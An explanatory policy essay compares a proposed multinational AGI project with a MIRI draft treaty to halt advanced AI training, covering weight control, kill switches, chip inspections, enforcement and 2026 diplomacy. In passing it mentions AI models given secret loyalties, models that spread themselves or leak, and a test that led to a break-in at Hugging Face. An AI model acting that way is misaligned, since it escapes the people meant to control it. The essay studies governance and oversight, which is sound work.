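The allies' strongest advantage is chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. Forethought's plan includes the Netherlands but not Taiwan among the founders, so they would lack one of their best bargaining tools unless Taiwan cooperated. The United States could also weaken this advantage by making more chips at home or acquiring enough before negotiations began.

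Allies can also give the project legitimacy. Countries outside it might have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because it would be hard to secretly persuade several governments to take part in one. Some researchers might also be more willing to work for a group of democracies than for the US government alone.

The United States would probably refuse to join a shared project if it felt sure of building AGI first on its own. Suppose being first is worth 100 to it and it has a 50% chance alone, for an expected gain of 50. A shared project that raises the chance to 80% but leaves it with 70% of the benefits has an expected gain of 56, which is slightly better. If it thinks its chance alone is 75%, it would do better to refuse, unless it also valued the lower risk of war or dictatorship under a shared project.

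The allies' threats might not persuade the United States. Belfield considers a joint project without the United States a distant second best for the allies, partly because those in East Asia need American protection against China. But Forethought expects countries to take bigger risks if they believe AGI is close, since being left out could then mean losing their independence. It also thinks the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little under its plan.

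Allies have a historical reason to be cautious about a shared AI project. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war.

Developers might refuse to take part because much of their executives' and employees' wealth is in company shares. Staff might also leave because of security measures against foreign intelligence services, which could require them to work in windowless rooms without personal devices and to let officials examine their finances and relationships. Some projects might exclude non-citizens.

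### Who would control the weights

Owning a share of the project would not necessarily give an ally any control over the project's AI. Belfield proposes putting the main data centers in the United States and having American security agencies protect them. If the US government decided to keep the model for itself, its allies would have legal rights but no copy of the weights.

To try to prevent this, Forethought proposes putting half the computers in other member countries and giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. The project would be forbidden to train its AI to be loyal to one country or person.

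Encryption protects weights in storage much better than weights in use. A data center has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the building may be able to copy them. The project would therefore need chips that hide the weights even from the chips' operators. The rule for unlocking the model might also alarm the United States, because the other eight founders could unlock it without US agreement.

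Kill switches have a similar weakness if soldiers can disconnect them. Chips that stop working without regular approval would be harder to seize, because cutting the connection would shut them down. Belfield describes chips like this, as well as ones that can't start a training run until several parties approve it. But if any one founder could withhold approval, it could hold the project to ransom, and a hacker could stop the project by compromising a single government. Requiring several founders to withhold approval together would reduce these risks, but the United States could then prevent a shutdown more easily by winning over a few of them.

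The contractor's engineers could also copy the model or give it a secret loyalty, so the members would need their own experts to audit the training.

Forethought's draft treaty, like the first Intelsat agreement, is temporary. Members would have until 2045, or five years after the project built AGI if that came sooner, to settle the permanent terms. Waiting is risky for the smaller members, because by then AGI might replace the researchers and chip companies that gave them their bargaining power. They would be safer settling the most important terms, especially control of the weights, before they contributed anything.

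## Proposals for a treaty that restricts AI development

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty under which every country would stop training more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, until researchers can make it safe. A shared project, by contrast, would still build AGI. They doubt that AI companies are on track to keep superintelligence under control, and they think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. The United States and China would lead the treaty, whereas Belfield's inspection agency would probably leave China out.

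### What the draft would ban

The draft sets limits on the number of computing operations that go into a model:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need advance approval, and developers could use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller training runs would need no permission.
- People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

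The ban would start at a hundredth of the computation that brings a developer under California's law. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals. Four of them, including this one, set such limits, and the other three would ban training only above 10^25 or 10^27 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do, and because better methods produce more capable models with the same computation.

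Those better methods are also why the draft restricts research. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today. If better methods cut that by a factor of 3 a year, the low end of Barnett's range, the model would take only 10^22 operations after about eight years, and anyone could train it without permission. At a factor of 60, the high end, that would happen in little more than two years.

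The draft would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to monitor. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their closest precedent is a 1946 US law that makes some nuclear information secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. American courts have never settled whether this violates the First Amendment.

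### How inspectors would find the chips

Inspectors would start by counting chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data center. Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations a second. At that rate, they would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach the threshold for the ban.

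| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the ban | Target for finding it | Useful methods for foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records, site visits |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records, site visits |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, site visits, monitoring of smugglers |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, site visits, monitoring of smugglers |
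| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, monitoring of smugglers, whistleblowers |

An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellites can detect the electrical equipment and waste heat of a site that size. Sixteen H100s use about as much power as 16 American homes and could fit in an ordinary office.

Each government would order owners to report their clusters and check the reports against sales records from chip makers and server companies. Foreign inspectors would examine samples of those records and visit suspicious sites. They might visit every aluminum smelter, for example, because a smelter's heavy power use could hide a data center. Owners would keep their chips but might have to move small clusters into a larger building and use them remotely. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even a broken chip would count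 until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed.

The treaty text gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but the timetable allows two years to find the smallest ones. Smuggled chips would be even harder to find because they leave few records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

New chips should be easier to track, since few factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors would follow each chip from the production of its processor and memory to its installation in a registered data center. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

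### How inspectors would check what the chips are doing

Once inspectors found a data center, they would need to know whether its chips were running an existing model or training a new one. A developer planning a training run of more than 10^22 operations would have to show the technical body its code and data before starting. During training, the body could demand copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

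For other work, operators would declare what their chips were doing. Inspectors could compare the declarations with the site's power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If an operator disguised prohibited training as 1% of its declared jobs, inspectors who reran 300 jobs chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the false ones.

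Replacing the fast cables between chips with slow ones could also make large training runs impractical. With 2025 methods, chips need to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so slow cables would prevent most training but allow ordinary use. Cameras and seals would help show that nobody had put the fast cables back.

Inspectors already have many of the tools for counting chips and guarding buildings. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. But nobody has built chips that can reliably report their own use when a government is trying to deceive the inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing such chips would take two to five years.

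*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data center and the outside world, which would give inspectors evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the chips. The method wouldn't reveal chips that a country hadn't declared. If no method gave enough confidence, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

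Deciding whether a model is doing something dangerous is harder than detecting training. The draft mostly doesn't restrict the use of existing models because, in 2025, they didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. METR's November 2026 review of automated research at Anthropic makes that assumption doubtful. If models can do the research that the treaty forbids people to do, inspectors would have to monitor what users ask models to do, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

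American and Chinese officials would check compliance with the research ban by interviewing researchers, tracking their job changes and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. These checks might be feasible for the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, but would be much less reliable against a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers.

### How governments could lose the option

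Barnett asks what would make a treaty like this one impossible by the time governments wanted it. *The Closing Window* sorts the dangers into four groups:

| Danger | How it could happen | Could governments undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| They lose track of hardware | Smuggling, secret stockpiles, more countries making advanced chips | With difficulty |
| Limits on computation stop working | More efficient methods, training across many small clusters | Almost impossible for efficient methods, difficult for scattered training |
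| Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model | A developer builds it, its weights leak, or it spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
| Restraint becomes politically too difficult | Dependence on AI, company lobbying, refusal of inspections, war between the United States and China | Sometimes |

The dangers can make one another worse. Hidden chips matter more as training becomes more efficient, because fewer can do the same work, and a dangerous model that can do AI research could produce the more efficient methods. Someone with leaked weights could also avoid the draft's controls on hardware. A cluster of 16 H100s, small enough to need no monitoring, has 1.28 terabytes of memory. That is enough to hold one of the largest open models, so the cluster's owner could run a leaked model of that size.

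The prospect of a treaty could also cause trouble, because a government that expects one has a reason to hide chips beforehand.

Barnett does not predict when governments will lose the option to restrict AI development. Nobody knows how many hidden chips would be too many, or can know what a model will be able to do until someone trains it, so governments may recognize the point of no return only after passing it. He recommends that they act early with fairly cheap measures, such as tracking existing chips, requiring new ones to report their location, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.

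These measures would keep a treaty possible without committing anyone to sign it. One drawback for controlling developers is that, if small customers had to rent, a few large cloud companies would have even more say over who can use advanced AI.

### What happens after a suspected violation

A country that suspected another of cheating would ask for an explanation. The accused country would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the treaty's Executive Council could order an inspection at short notice, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours.

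The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and it would need consensus to order an inspection. Either country could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft bases its inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft would be much stronger if it copied this rule as well.

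If the Council found a violation, it could demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could attack a data center by cyber or military means to prevent superintelligence. The attacker wouldn't need permission in advance, but it would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

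Scher and colleagues argue that openly describing the use of force strengthens deterrence and makes abuse less likely. However, a country could act on mistaken intelligence, and a nuclear-armed opponent might retaliate despite having promised not to.

### Who would hold power under the treaty

The treaty would take power from developers and give much of it to the American and Chinese governments. Their Council would appoint the head of the technical body, and either government could veto that body's decisions. Other countries might later join the Council, but the draft doesn't guarantee them a seat.

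If a French company wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^23 operations, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve in writing. France would have no vote on an American company's training run of the same size.

The head of the technical body could authorize exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars, medicine and other activities they considered safe. These exceptions could exceed the ban's limits unless the United States or China objected. The two governments could also amend the treaty together without anyone else's consent.

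The ban applies to governments as well as companies, so the United States and China could not lawfully train advanced models for themselves without an exception. But they could keep the models they already had, and other countries would gain no right to use them. American and Chinese military data centers could also receive lighter inspections than commercial ones. The main protection against abuse is that each government would want to stop the other from gaining an advantage. That protection fails if they agree on an exception that benefits both and harms everyone else.

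The draft puts some limits on surveillance. Inspectors could not take data away from a training site, and the technical body would have to log access to sensitive material. A researcher's government could attend the interviews to prevent misconduct. But the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the United States and China. Only member countries could raise a dispute, so a wrongly accused researcher would have to rely on a domestic court or a sympathetic government.

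Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is more dangerous, because as few as one to ten people might control superintelligence. This is a strong argument if superintelligence is close, but if it's decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it was meant to prevent. An independent court and a public list of exceptions would reduce the risk of abuse without weakening the ban.

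### What the United States and China would gain or lose

The United States would give up much of its advantage in AI by accepting a halt, but pausing on its own would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months. The United States also has reason to fear that China would continue in secret, so inspections are especially valuable to it as the leader.

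China has reason to fear that without a treaty, the United States could build superintelligence first and gain a decisive advantage. But a treaty would freeze China's position while it was behind. It would also require China to reveal its chips' locations to its main rival. Gathering the chips in known places would make them easier to inspect but also easier to attack.

In return, the draft offers China looser US export controls, since members could normally buy AI chips from one another. Sales of chipmaking machines would need approval from both governments, so the United States could still prevent China from expanding its own chip production.

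The leader and the follower in an AI race may value a treaty differently. Suppose, for example, that winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing it is worth −100, and a treaty is worth 0. If the leader has a 70% chance of winning, the race is worth 40 to it and −40 to the follower, so only the follower should sign.

Suppose the race might also end in a catastrophe worth −1,000 to each side. If the chance of this is 1%, the race is still worth about 30 to the leader. At 10%, it is worth −64, and the leader should sign too. The break-even risk is about 4%, so the negotiations may depend more on how dangerous American officials believe the race is than on any concession from China. The follower could still refuse if it thought it was about to overtake the leader, or if it expected the treaty to make its disadvantage permanent.

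Other countries would have less influence over the terms. Those without leading developers would give up little by accepting the ban, and joining would let them buy chips that non-members couldn't. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is harder to include, because China doesn't recognize it as a state. It could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

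A country could leave the treaty, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. It is hard to see who could force the United States or China to do this. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. This would make their promises more credible, but either country might also use the switches in an unrelated crisis.

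### How far diplomacy has come

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. In one possible sequence, the United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would later exchange confidential information about their most important systems and warn each other before large training runs. Binding limits would follow after they had tested the inspections.

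When the UN Security Council discussed AI on September 23, 2026, the United States rejected international controls, while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China's position makes sense for a country that is behind. China also gives up little by supporting shared governance while the United States refuses, and supporting it is much easier than admitting American inspectors to Chinese data centers.

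Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for systems to evaluate advanced AI and verify agreements. A ban on a particular use would be easier to negotiate than a halt, since both countries could continue the race. Enforcing it would still require monitoring how people use existing models.

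Six governments and ten companies initially signed the Paris Call of November 9, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including the United Kingdom and Japan. Neither the United States nor China signed. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta.

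Developers that signed promised to be able to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. This would cover tests like the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act probably doesn't cover such tests. The developers also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories agreed to share information about serious incidents.

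The Paris Call sets no limit on training and creates no inspectors. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked effective means of enforcement. The Dutch text lists verification among the areas that need immediate results but doesn't explain who would verify what, and the Canadian text omits the word "verification".

At the end of a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips, so that poorer countries would have a basic level of computing power. Such pools could help a future treaty, because a few regional data centers would be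 easier to inspect than many small ones, and access to them would give countries a reason to join.

Guterres called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that the companies building AI must be accountable. He cannot compel countries to negotiate. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that he leaves office at the end of December. His successor will have to persuade the United States to discuss the kind of international controls it rejected in September.
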